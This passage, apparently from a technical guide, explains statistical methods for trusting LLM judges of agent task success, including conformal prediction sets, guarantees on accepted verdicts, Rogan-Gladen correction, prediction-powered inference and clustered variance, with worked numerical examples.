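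Empty sets appear when the cut-off is below 0.5, which happens when the judge is right more often than the target requires. With a cut-off of 0.40, an outcome needs a probability of at least 0.60 to be included, so a run with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 gets an empty set. An empty set is always a miss, because every run either succeeds or fails. You can send these runs to a person, or fill the set with the more likely outcome, which can only raise coverage.

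Temperature scaling the scores beforehand doesn't change the prediction sets, because it keeps the scores in the same order. Platt scaling with a constant term can change them, because the constant moves the scores of successes and failures in opposite directions.

The method also needs probabilities that vary. A judge that always gives its verdict a probability of 1 gets a score of 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong. If it is right on 86% of runs, like the judge in the running example, the cut-off for 90% coverage will usually be 1, and you send every run to a person. If it is right on 95%, the cut-off will usually be 0, and you accept every verdict. Judges that reason at length before the verdict often have token probabilities this extreme.

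### What the 90% covers

The guarantee holds however bad the judge is, so it doesn't ensure that accepted verdicts are accurate. For example, suppose a judge ignores the run and picks a probability at random between 0 and 1. Its scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the cut-off is about 0.90. The set contains both outcomes for the 80% of runs with probabilities from 0.10 to 0.90. The other 20% get a single outcome, so their verdicts are accepted, but half of them are wrong. Those errors make up 10% of all runs, so coverage is still 90%.

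A set with both outcomes can't be wrong, so the misses all fall on the accepted verdicts (and on any empty sets). If coverage is exactly 90% and no sets are empty, then

error rate among accepted verdicts = 0.10 / share of runs accepted.

If you accept 40% of the runs, a quarter of the accepted verdicts are wrong.

The 90% coverage is also an average over successes and failures. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90 of the 99 labelled runs, and the judge gives every run a 0.95 chance of success. The 90th smallest score is 0.05, so every prediction set contains only "success". Coverage is around 90%, but the method misses every failure.

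The 90% is an average over all the labelled samples you might have drawn, so the coverage for your particular sample can be higher or lower. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the coverage for one sample follows a beta distribution. With 99 labels and a 90% target, its standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 101) = 0.03, or 3 points, and 95% of samples give a coverage between about 83% and 95%. They suggest about 1,000 labelled examples, which usually puts coverage between 88% and 92%. *OSReward* has about that many runs in total.

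### Separate cut-offs for successes and failures

The remedy for a lenient judge is to set one cut-off using the labelled successes and another using the labelled failures. The 90% guarantee then holds separately for true successes and true failures.

Suppose a judge gives nearly every success a probability of success of at least 0.30, but also gives 20% of failures a probability above 0.70. If each example's score is one minus the probability given to its true label, a single cut-off of 0.70 covers almost all successes and 80% of failures. With equal numbers of each in the labelled sample, average coverage is about 90%, but one failure in five is accepted as a pass.

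Now suppose the cut-off from the successes alone is 0.30 and the cut-off from the failures alone is 0.85. "Success" stays in the set if the probability of success is at least 0.70, and "failure" stays if that probability is at most 0.85.

| Judge's probability of success | Single cut-off | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.85 | Accept the pass | Accept the pass |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | Accept the pass | Send to a person |
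| 0.30 to 0.70 | Send to a person | Accept the fail |
| Below 0.30 | Accept the fail | Accept the fail |

The share of failures accepted as passes drops from 20% to 10%, but up to 10% of successes may now be accepted as fails. If wrong passes do more harm than wrong fails, you can use α = 0.05 for failures and a larger α for successes.

Separate cut-offs still work for an agent with a different success rate, provided the judge treats that agent's successes and failures as it did the labelled ones. They also let you over-sample the rarer outcome when labelling, but you need at least nine labelled runs of each outcome for 90% coverage.

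Even this doesn't limit the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. If an agent succeeds on 100 of 1,000 runs and 10% of the 900 failures are wrongly accepted as passes, there are 90 wrong passes and at most 100 correct ones, so nearly half of the accepted passes could be wrong.

### Intervals for ratings

Most published tests of conformal prediction on language-model judges have the judges rate text. For ratings, the method returns a range instead of a set of outcomes, and a wide range means the same as a set containing both outcomes.

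In September 2025, Sheng and colleagues tested nine conformal methods with three judges: GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The judges rated texts from 1 to 5, and each method used the probabilities of the five rating tokens to build an interval that should contain the human rating 90% of the time. The researchers used half of each dataset to set the intervals and half to test them, and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

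The table shows the average width and coverage of the intervals that four methods produce with GPT-4o mini. The ratings of consistency and coherence come from 1,600 summaries. CosmosQA and DROP are sets of about 200 answers to reasoning questions.

| Method | Consistency | Coherence | CosmosQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric CQR | 1.25, 95% | 2.91, 94% | 3.90, 99% | 3.91, 99% |
| LVD | 1.01, 92% | 2.73, 90% | 3.10, 84% | 2.49, 83% |
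| R2CCP | 0.69, 91% | 2.62, 90% | 2.96, 86% | 2.43, 85% |
| CHR | 0.67, 89% | 2.41, 83% | 2.54, 73% | 1.86, 69% |

A scale from 1 to 5 is 4 points wide, so an interval of width 3.9 excludes almost nothing. On the small reasoning sets, the methods mostly either missed the 90% target or reached it with intervals too wide to be informative. CHR covered 69% to 82% of the human ratings across all three judges and four reasoning sets.

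Small samples alone can't explain the poor calibration, although Sheng and colleagues suggest that they led to it. Over random splits of one dataset, a correctly applied conformal method should average at least 90% coverage with any number of labels. Having few labels makes coverage vary more between splits but doesn't lower the average. A departure from the procedure seems more likely, such as using the same examples to fit the model behind the intervals and to set the cut-off. A small sample also can't explain why, on the 1,600 summaries, two methods designed for ordered categories covered only 14% to 15% of the fluency ratings with GPT-4o mini.

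Rounding the ends of the intervals to ratings that people could give raised coverage considerably. For example, an interval from 2.2 to 3.9 can become 2 to 4. For LVD with Qwen2.5-72B on one reasoning set, coverage rose from 86% to 96% while the average width stayed at 1.91. CHR's coverage also rose, but was still only 79% to 87% on the reasoning sets.

The midpoint of the interval was also a better estimate of the human rating than the judge's own score. For GPT-4o mini's fluency ratings, using the midpoint reduced the mean squared error from 3.91 to 0.44. Much of that gain comes from shifting the ratings onto the human scale, which any correction fitted to human labels would also do. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, from April 2026, examines the conformal uncertainty of judges that also see images.

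### Merging intervals from several judges

Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, merges the intervals of several judges by averaging their lower ends and their upper ends, giving more weight to judges that have agreed better with the others. If three equally weighted judges return 2.0 to 4.0, 2.6 to 4.2 and 3.0 to 5.0, the merged interval is 2.53 to 4.40. The union of the intervals is too wide, and the intersection can exclude the right answer.

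Averaging loses the coverage guarantee, so a second conformal step restores it. The method uses labelled examples set aside for this step to measure how far each human rating lies outside the merged interval, counting distances inside it as negative. It then finds the 90% cut-off of those distances and extends both ends of the interval by that amount. If the cut-off is 0.3, the interval above becomes 2.23 to 4.70. The guarantee holds for any weights, as long as they weren't chosen using those examples.

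The theory is sound, but the published results don't show a benefit. Liu used the same three judges and datasets as Sheng and colleagues, and the merged figures are close to the average of the judges' individual figures, so picking one judge at random would do about as well. For CHR on CosmosQA, the judges' coverage averages 74.1%, and the merged coverage is 74.0%. Coverage of the merged CHR intervals was 71% to 79% on the reasoning sets, although the second step should have raised it to at least 90% on average. Either Liu didn't apply that step as described, or its assumptions didn't hold.

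For success or failure, an easier way to use several judges is to average their probabilities and run split conformal prediction once on the average. The guarantee still holds because it doesn't depend on where the probabilities came from. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, from October 2026, instead weights each verdict in the combined result by a conformal measure of its plausibility, so uncertain verdicts count for less rather than going to a person.

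### A guarantee for the accepted verdicts

Often we only need to know what fraction of the accepted verdicts are wrong. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) controls this fraction by accepting a verdict only if the judge's confidence is above a threshold. The threshold is set so that, with high probability, accepted verdicts match human labels at a chosen rate.

The procedure has two settings. α is the highest error rate allowed among accepted verdicts, and δ is the chance that the labelled sample is unrepresentative enough for the error rate to exceed α.

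1. List the thresholds to try, from strictest to loosest, before looking at the labels.
2. At the first threshold, count the labelled runs that the judge would accept and the errors among them.
3. Find the highest error rate that is still compatible with so few errors. This is the rate at which a count that low would have probability δ.
4. If that rate is at most α, move to the next threshold. Stop at the first one that fails, and use the last one that passed.

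For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, a threshold passes if it accepts at least this many labelled runs:

| Errors among the accepted runs | Accepted runs needed | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 0% |
| 2 | 52 | 3.8% |
| 5 | 91 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 152 | 6.6% |

The observed error rate has to be well below 10%, because a small sample can understate the true rate. The fixed order also guards against luck. If you tested fifty thresholds and kept the most lenient one that passed, it might have passed by chance. The starting threshold can't be so strict that fewer than 22 labelled runs meet it, because then the first test fails and the procedure accepts nothing.

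Jung and colleagues tested this on pairs of texts, where the judge chooses the better one. They used 500 labelled pairs and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits. For summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people, the results were:

| Rule for accepting a verdict | Share accepted | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, every verdict | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence of at least 0.9 | 90% | 42% |
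| GPT-4, threshold that reached 90% on the labelled pairs | 58% | 48% |
| Three judges, thresholds from the procedure above | 56% | 91% |

Choosing the threshold that just reaches 90% on the labelled pairs misses that target about half the time, because it leaves no margin for sampling error. The full procedure met the target in 91% of splits, as δ = 0.1 requires, and accepted almost as many verdicts.

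The three judges form a cascade. Mistral-7B, a small model, judges each pair first. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if necessary. A pair goes unjudged only if all three models' confidence is too low. On chatbot answers with an 85% target, the cascade accepted verdicts on 63% of pairs, and fewer than a fifth of those needed GPT-4. These are old models, but the same arrangement could save money with newer ones.

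The number of accepted verdicts depends on how well the judge's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Jung and colleagues improved this separation by showing the judge examples labelled by one person, asking for its choice, repeating this for up to five people and averaging the answers. With GPT-4 on one dataset, this method had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for ordinary token probabilities. Using it to judge agents' runs would take a lot of compute, because every example would be a whole run.

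People also disagreed more about the pairs that the judges declined. On average, 90% of annotators chose the majority answer on accepted pairs, compared with 82% on declined ones. A single person's label may therefore be least reliable on the runs that judges leave to people, so it makes sense to have two people label each one.

Someone who wants only successful runs for a training set can apply the procedure just to passes, counting only the labelled runs that the judge passed. This directly limits the share of failures in the training data.

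### Stricter targets and a second look

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies a similar procedure to judges that decide whether another model's answer to a factual question is correct, without seeing a reference answer. This is closer to judging task success than choosing between two texts is. If a verdict is too uncertain, the judge searches the web and tries again, with a separate threshold. If the new verdict is still too uncertain, the case is left for a person.

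The tests used 2,000 questions from each of four datasets and four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters. With an error limit of 20%, the method often accepted most of the judges' verdicts. With a limit of 5%, it accepted at most 21% on any dataset, and less than 1% in at least half of the 32 combinations. A 5% limit is of little use with a weak judge, because a person still has to judge nearly all the cases.

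On one dataset, with the 20% limit, Qwen3-8B accepted 7% of verdicts without the second-look search and 82% with it. The equivalent for a judge of agents might be opening more screenshots when it is unsure after the first reading. This second step needs its own test on labelled data, because tools helped GPT-5.5 on long runs but made Qwen worse.

Badshah and colleagues prove the guarantee for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but their main results come from searching many pairs for the one that accepts the most verdicts. They also report a stricter version that corrects for this search. The labels in their main results come from a language model that compared each answer with a reference, so the limit applies to disagreements with that model.

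### Tests on agents and robots

Few studies have tested these methods on judges of task success. The closest is *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), which attaches a guarantee to a judge's verdicts on individual agent runs and examines how much of the evaluation the judge can take over. It also recommends resampling whole tasks, because attempts at the same task are correlated. The simple procedures above assume exchangeable runs, but repeated attempts at the same tasks aren't exchangeable with a run on a new task. Keeping one random attempt per task safely avoids this problem but discards data.

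In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) monitor agents that answer questions and solve mathematics problems. A judge scores the run after every step, and the method raises an alarm if the evidence of failure crosses a threshold. To set the threshold, they find the strongest evidence of failure at any step of each labelled successful run, then choose a value that few of those runs exceed. This limits the share of successes that the method wrongly flags, but not the share of failures that it misses. Swapping the roles of success and failure would limit the share of missed failures instead.

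On one set of questions, with a limit of 40% on wrongly flagged successes, they found:

| Method | Successes wrongly flagged | Failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores, with the limit itself as the cut-off | 60% | 84% |
| Judge's scores, threshold from labelled successes | 12% | 36% |
| Combined evidence from all steps, threshold from labelled successes | 31% | 78% |

Recalibrating the judge's scores with isotonic regression didn't keep false alarms within the limit. The false-alarm rate is the share of all successes that receive a low score, and calibration doesn't limit that share.

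Most of the work on robots concerns alarms during a run. *SAFE* (2025) uses conformal prediction to set a threshold on a failure score, and when the score crosses it, the robot stops or a person takes over. The guarantees in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) and *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) also cover only successful runs. They limit false alarms, but they could still hold if a robot failed without setting off an alarm. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out the "n + 1" correction, so it describes its error level as approximate. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) comes closer to task success because it chooses the threshold for asking an expert based on whether complete runs succeed.

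These systems monitor the robot's controller or its surroundings while the robot works. No one appears to have published a test of prediction sets for a vision-language model that judges from a finished video whether the robot succeeded.

The labels need as much care as the method. *Conf-Gen* (2026) has a web agent attempt *WebVoyager* tasks repeatedly and guarantees, at a chosen rate, that the selected attempts include a success. With a single attempt the agent succeeded about 60% of the time, and with more attempts the guaranteed rate rose to nearly 80%. But a language-model judge labelled the attempts used to set the threshold and to test it. If that judge is lenient, the real rate is lower than the guaranteed one, and the test can't detect the difference because it relies on the same judge.

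### When the agent changes

With a new agent, the labelled runs no longer represent the ones you want to judge. Sometimes only the mix of tasks has changed, and reweighting can correct for that. Suppose half of 100 labelled runs are desktop tasks and half are web tasks, but 90% of the new runs are desktop tasks. Each labelled desktop run then gets a weight of 1.8 and each web run 0.2, and you calculate the cut-off from the weighted scores. Reweighting reduces the effective sample size, in this case to about 61 equally weighted runs.

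Reweighting by task type can't help if the new agent's failures look more convincing than the old agent's, because the old cut-off then lets more of them through. *SAFECAST* (2026) notes that the thresholds in robot failure detectors generally come from the original conditions, and studies how to keep detection reliable when conditions change. Jung and colleagues found that their guarantee still held when the labelled pairs and the test pairs came from different chatbots, but switching chatbots on the same kinds of question may be a milder test than switching to an agent that fails in new ways.

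When collecting a new labelled sample isn't practical, a person can still label 22 accepted verdicts, chosen at random from the new agent's runs on different tasks. If all 22 are right, you can be 90% confident that fewer than about 10% of the accepted verdicts are wrong. If several are wrong, the old threshold no longer works, and you need new labels to set another one.

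## Putting a confidence interval on one agent's success rate

Checking a sample of accepted verdicts shows whether to trust those verdicts, but estimating how often the agent succeeds requires correcting the judge's pass rate for the whole batch. In the running example, the judge passed 500 of 1,000 runs, and the textbook interval of 47% to 53% missed the true rate of 40%. A better interval needs a different centre, and it has to be wider because the correction depends on a limited number of human labels.

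### Solving for the true success rate

The correction solves the earlier formula for the expected pass rate p to find the true success rate θ:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = J × θ + (1 − specificity),

and therefore

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J.

In the running example, the estimated true success rate is (0.50 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.40. The judge would pass 20% of the runs even if the agent failed every one, and each percentage point of true success adds 0.75 points to the pass rate. Subtracting 20 points from the judge's 50% pass rate and dividing the remaining 30 by 0.75 therefore gives 40%.

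Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Papers on AI judges write it in several ways. For example, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) divides by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which equals J.

The formula can return impossible values. If the judge had passed 15% of the runs, the estimate would be (0.15 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75, or about −7%. People usually report 0 instead, but a clearly negative estimate suggests the judge's specificity is higher on these runs than in the labelled sample.

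### Three sources of uncertainty

The corrected rate inherits sampling error from the runs that only the judge has graded, from the labelled failures and from the labelled successes. With n unlabelled runs, m₀ labelled failures and m₁ labelled successes, its approximate variance is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J².

Suppose people also label 200 runs, drawn at random from the same population as the 1,000. They find 80 successes and 120 failures. The judge passes 76 of the successes and 24 of the failures.

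| Source | Calculation | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unlabelled runs | 0.50 × 0.50 / 1,000 | 0.000250 | 30% |
| 120 labelled failures | 0.60² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 120 | 0.000480 | 58% |
| 80 labelled successes | 0.40² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 80 | 0.000095 | 12% |

The total is 0.000825. Dividing by 0.75² gives 0.00147, and the square root is 0.038. The 95% interval is therefore 40% ± 7.5 points, more than twice as wide as the textbook interval around the raw pass rate. Judging 10,000 runs instead of 1,000 would narrow it only to ±6.4 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels.

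This formula has the same weakness as the textbook one when a proportion is close to 0 or 1. If the judge passes all 20 labelled successes, the formula treats its sensitivity as exactly 1, with no uncertainty at all. Lee and colleagues therefore use an adjusted interval, which Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel developed for disease surveys:

1. Add one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to the labelled successes, and do the same for the labelled failures. The 20 out of 20 becomes 21 out of 22.
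2. Add about two passes and two fails to the unlabelled runs (1.92 of each, for a 95% interval).
3. Recompute θ and the variance from the new numbers.
4. Shift the centre by 2 × 1.96² × [θ × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/(m₁ + 2) − (1 − θ) × specificity × (1 − specificity)/(m₀ + 2)].
5. Cut off anything below 0 or above 1.

In the running example, the adjustment barely matters: the interval changes from 32.5–47.5% to 32.1–47.5%.

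Lee and colleagues tested the adjusted interval on simulated judges with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test items and 200 labels. In 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true success rates, it contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. The interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few success rates.

They also tried it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and a random 10% of the human votes served as labels. The intervals for six chatbots' win rates contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

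### Dividing labels between successes and failures

In the table above, the labelled failures contribute five times as much uncertainty as the labelled successes, so labelling more failures and fewer successes would help. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for a judge that is fairly accurate on both:

labelled failures / labelled successes ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)).

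Here the ratio is 1 × √(0.20 / 0.05) = 2, so 200 labels should cover about 133 failures and 67 successes. That split gives an interval of ±7.4 points, compared with ±7.8 for 100 of each. Minimising the variance exactly would give a split of about 147 and 53, with an interval of ±7.3 points.

Since you don't know the error rates in advance, Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with, for example, ten successes and ten failures. Suppose the judge gets all ten successes and eight of the ten failures right. After adding the imaginary verdicts, the estimated error rates are 1/12 for successes and 3/12 for failures, and the rule gives 127 failures and 73 successes.

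You don't know whether a run succeeded until someone has labelled it, so if you are paying people to label runs, discarding surplus successes saves nothing. The rule is most useful when you already have a pool of runs with known outcomes, for instance from scripted checks, and only need to decide which ones to show the judge.

### When the correction is worse than ignoring the judge

The 200 labels can also provide an estimate on their own. Of the labelled runs, 80 succeeded, which is 40%, and the textbook interval is

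1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 200) = ±6.8 points.

That interval is narrower than the ±7.5 from the Rogan-Gladen correction, which used the same labels and 1,000 more runs. The correction uses the labelled runs only to measure the judge's error rates and does not use their 40% success rate.

With enough unlabelled runs, Rogan-Gladen overtakes the labels alone. In this example, it needs more than 2,500. Lee and colleagues work out when this is possible with unlimited judging and a large labelled sample. The condition is

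θ(1 − θ) ≥ [(1 − θ) × specificity × (1 − specificity) + θ × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)] / J².

If a judge is equally accurate on successes and failures, the correction can beat the labels alone only when that accuracy is at least 85.4%. At 90% accuracy, it can do so for agents that succeed between 17% and 83% of the time.

None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot comparisons. Judges of computer use may do better than judges of chatbot answers, because whether a file was saved is less a matter of taste than which answer is better. Sun and colleagues' best judge, with a sensitivity of 0.911 and a specificity of 0.889, would meet the condition for most agents.

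### Starting from the human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the labelled success rate and uses the judge to adjust it:

estimate = labelled success rate + λ × (pass rate on unlabelled runs − pass rate on labelled runs).

The difference in brackets shows whether the labelled sample happened to be unusually easy or hard. Suppose that, by luck, 90 of the 200 labelled runs succeeded instead of 80, and the judge passed 108 of them, or 54%. It passed only 50% of the unlabelled runs, so the labelled ones were probably a little easier than average. With λ = 0.6, the estimate is

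0.45 + 0.6 × (0.50 − 0.54) = 0.426.

The judge's bias cancels out because it affects both pass rates equally. A judge that passes too many runs does so in the labelled sample as well.

Ordinary PPI uses λ = 1. A follow-up paper, *PPI++* (2023), lets the weight vary. At λ = 0 you ignore the judge and use only the human labels. Any weight fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate, so you can choose the one with the smallest variance. For pass/fail verdicts, that is

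λ = (success rate among passes − success rate among fails) × n / (n + m),

where m is the number of labelled runs. In the running example, 76 of the 100 labelled runs that the judge passed were successes, as were 4 of the 100 that it failed. The best weight is (0.76 − 0.04) × 1,000 / 1,200 = 0.60.

The variance with that weight is

θ(1 − θ)/m × [1 − ρ² × n/(n + m)],

where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and true labels:

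ρ² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / (p(1 − p)) = 0.5625 × 0.24 / 0.25 = 0.54.

The success rate estimated from the labels alone has a variance of 0.24 / 200 = 0.0012. Adding the judge's verdicts multiplies this variance by 1 − 0.54 × 1,000 / 1,200 = 0.55, which gives 0.00066, or an interval of ±5.0 percentage points.

Getting a variance that low from human labels alone would take 0.24 / 0.00066 = 364 labels. The judge therefore replaces about 160 extra human labels, which would take around 130 hours at the 47 minutes per run that Sun and colleagues' labelling took.

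### Four estimates compared

The next table repeats the calculation for a weaker agent and for a poor judge. Each column has 1,000 unlabelled runs and 200 labelled ones.

| | Running example | Agent succeeds 10% of the time | Judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 | ±4.2 | ±6.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±7.5 | ±8.0 | ±24.3 |
| PPI | ±5.9 | ±6.1 | ±8.7 |
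| PPI++ | ±5.0 | ±3.7 | ±6.5 |

Ordinary PPI does worse than the labels alone in the last two columns. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) states that this happens when the variance of the predictions is more than twice their covariance with the true outcomes. PPI++ avoids the problem by giving a less informative judge less weight. In the last column the weight is 0.24, and the interval is still slightly narrower than with labels alone.

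The Rogan-Gladen estimate is inaccurate with a poor judge because it divides by J. In the last column, the raw pass rate would be 47%, 7 points too high, but the Rogan-Gladen estimate would typically miss by about 12 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 analysis that showed this correction can increase the overall error.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. If you estimate the error rates from the same labelled sample, the Rogan-Gladen estimate equals the PPI formula with λ = 1/J. The variance rises as λ moves away from its best value, which is below 1 for an imperfect judge. Since 1/J is above 1, Rogan-Gladen is further from the best value than PPI, which uses λ = 1. In the running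 example, the weights are 0.6 for PPI++, which is the best value, 1 for PPI and 1.33 for Rogan-Gladen.

Chen and colleagues also ran simulations with 2,000 items and 20, 100 or 200 labels. With a judge that was right 60% of the time on both successes and failures, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

They then used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. Each comparison had 414 to 494 human votes, and they used a random 10% as labels, repeating the split 1,000 times. These are 90% intervals:

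| Method | Share of intervals containing the true win rate | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | From 0% to nearly 100% | – |
| Rogan-Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 points |
| PPI | Slightly over 90% | 35 to 44 points |
| PPI++ | About 90% | 27 to 30 points |

PPI++ was clearly the best of these methods, but the comparison did not include an interval computed from the human labels alone. With 41 to 49 labels and a win rate near 50%, that textbook interval would be about 24 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the PPI++ interval. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, so their verdicts could add little information. PPI++ is guaranteed to do no worse than the labels alone only in large samples, and a few dozen labels may be too few.

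### If the labelled runs come from somewhere else

PPI++ assumes that the labelled and unlabelled runs come from the same population. Labelling a random sample of the agent's own runs guarantees this. But people often want to reuse old labels, or have deliberately collected equal numbers of successes and failures, and either can violate the assumption.

Suppose the labelled sample has 100 successes and 100 failures, while the agent still succeeds 40% of the time. The judge passes 95 of the successes and 20 of the failures, a pass rate of 57.5%. The formula for the best weight gives about 0.64 here, so PPI++ returns

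0.50 + 0.64 × (0.50 − 0.575) = 0.452,

about 5 points too high. Collecting more labels in the same way wouldn't remove this error. Rogan-Gladen uses a weight of 1/0.75 = 1.33 and returns 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, which is correct.

Rogan-Gladen's large weight makes it imprecise but also robust. When the judge's pass rates differ between two samples, PPI++ treats part of the gap as chance and corrects only for the rest, while Rogan-Gladen treats the whole gap as a real difference in success rates. This adds noise when both samples come from the same population, but it is necessary when the samples come from different populations.

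Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations that kept the true success rate at 50% in the test data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled data. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, while the PPI estimate became biased.

Rogan-Gladen allows the success rate to differ between the two samples, but it requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length, style and prompt type could all change a judge's error rates.

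The choice between PPI++ and Rogan-Gladen depends mostly on where the labels come from. If you can label a random sample of the agent's own runs, PPI++ is better. If you have to reuse labels from a sample with a different success rate, Rogan-Gladen is safer, provided you have some evidence that the judge's error rates carry over to the agent's runs.

### Choosing runs by the judge's verdict

There is another way to compute nearly the same estimate as PPI++, and it allows you to choose which runs to label. You apply the success rates among labelled passes and fails to the judge's overall pass rate:

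0.50 × 0.76 + 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.40.

Chen and colleagues show that, in large samples, this method is as precise as PPI++ with the best weight. It needs only a random sample of the judge's passes and another of its fails, and the samples can differ in size. You know the verdicts before anyone labels a run, so this design is easier to carry out than one that fixes the number of true successes and failures.

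In the running example, passes should get more of the labels because 24% of them are wrong, compared with 4% of the fails. If you label 137 passes and 63 fails from 1,200 judged runs, the interval is ±4.8 points, slightly narrower than the ±5.0 from a fully random sample.

When the judge is strict and the agent is weak, most of the uncertainty can come from the rejected runs instead. In *CUA-Universe*, the judge was wrong about 5% of the runs it rejected but only 1% of those it accepted. If a judge like that rejected most of an agent's runs, the rejected runs should get most of the labels.

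### How many labels a judge can save

More judging helps only up to a point. As the number of unlabelled runs grows, the factor by which the judge multiplies the value of your labels approaches

1 / (1 − ρ²).

In the running example, the judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1 / 0.46 = 2.2. Even with unlimited judging, 200 labels can't give more precision than about 435 would without the judge. An interval of ±3 points would take about 470 labels with the judge and 1,020 without it.

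In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that no unbiased method can beat this limit using only verdicts and a random sample of true labels. They also prove that if the judge's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the agent's success rate, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of labels you need.

This second limit does not apply to the running example, because the judge is right on 86% of runs and the agent succeeds on only 40%. If the agent's success rate rose to 95%, the same judge would be right on 94% of its runs, and the limit would apply. The actual factor would then be at most 1.5, so the judge helps less as the agent gets better.

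Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on human comparisons of chatbot answers. The possible gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models you use.

For agents, the important question is whether judging a task is easier than doing it. A judge may spot a missing column in a finished spreadsheet far more reliably than an agent can build the spreadsheet, and it may be much more accurate at seeing whether a cup is on the shelf than a robot is at putting it there. Dorner and colleagues extend the result to judges that are more accurate than the agent. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent, the largest possible factor is four instead of two.

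In PPI++, you can replace each pass or fail with the judge's probability of success, which can carry more information, and leave the rest of the method unchanged. When Dorner and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the gain increased for every model they evaluated, although it stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. The change will help little if the judge's probabilities are nearly all 0 or 1.

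High accuracy alone doesn't make a judge useful here. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time and a judge passes a random 90% of the runs. The judge is right 82% of the time and its pass rate matches the agent's success rate, but its verdicts are uncorrelated with the outcomes. Using this judge doesn't reduce the number of labels you need, because you would need those labels to find out that its pass rate was correct.

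In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends, as a rule of thumb, aiming for a judge with ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using one below 0.2. In his simulations, a judge with ρ² = 0.4 multiplied the value of the human labels by about 1.5. For pass/fail verdicts, the two thresholds correspond to a Cohen's kappa between judge and human of roughly 0.6 and 0.43.

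### Repeated attempts at the same task

All the intervals so far assume 1,000 independent runs, which ten attempts at each of 100 tasks are not.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a sample from a larger population of possible tasks. The variance of an average score then has two parts. One is the variation in difficulty between tasks, and the other is the luck of each attempt. With N tasks and K attempts at each,

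variance = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / K) / N.

Suppose the agent's chances of success on different tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance between tasks is 1/12, and the average variance within a task is 1/6. With 100 tasks and ten attempts each, the variance of the estimated success rate is (1/12 + 1/60) / 100 = 0.001, which gives a 95% interval of ±6.2 points. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent would give ±3.1 points, half the correct width.

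More attempts per task can't remove the variation between tasks. In this example, compared with one attempt per task, two attempts cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. Adding tasks has no such limit, so for a fixed number of runs, more tasks are better than more attempts per task.

You can correct the interval without knowing each task's difficulty. Each run's deviation is its verdict minus the overall pass rate. For every pair of different runs on the same task, you multiply the two deviations. You then add up these products, counting each pair twice, and divide the sum by the square of the total number of runs. Adding the result to the ordinary variance gives the clustered variance. If runs on the same task tend to have the same outcome, the products are mostly positive and the interval widens.

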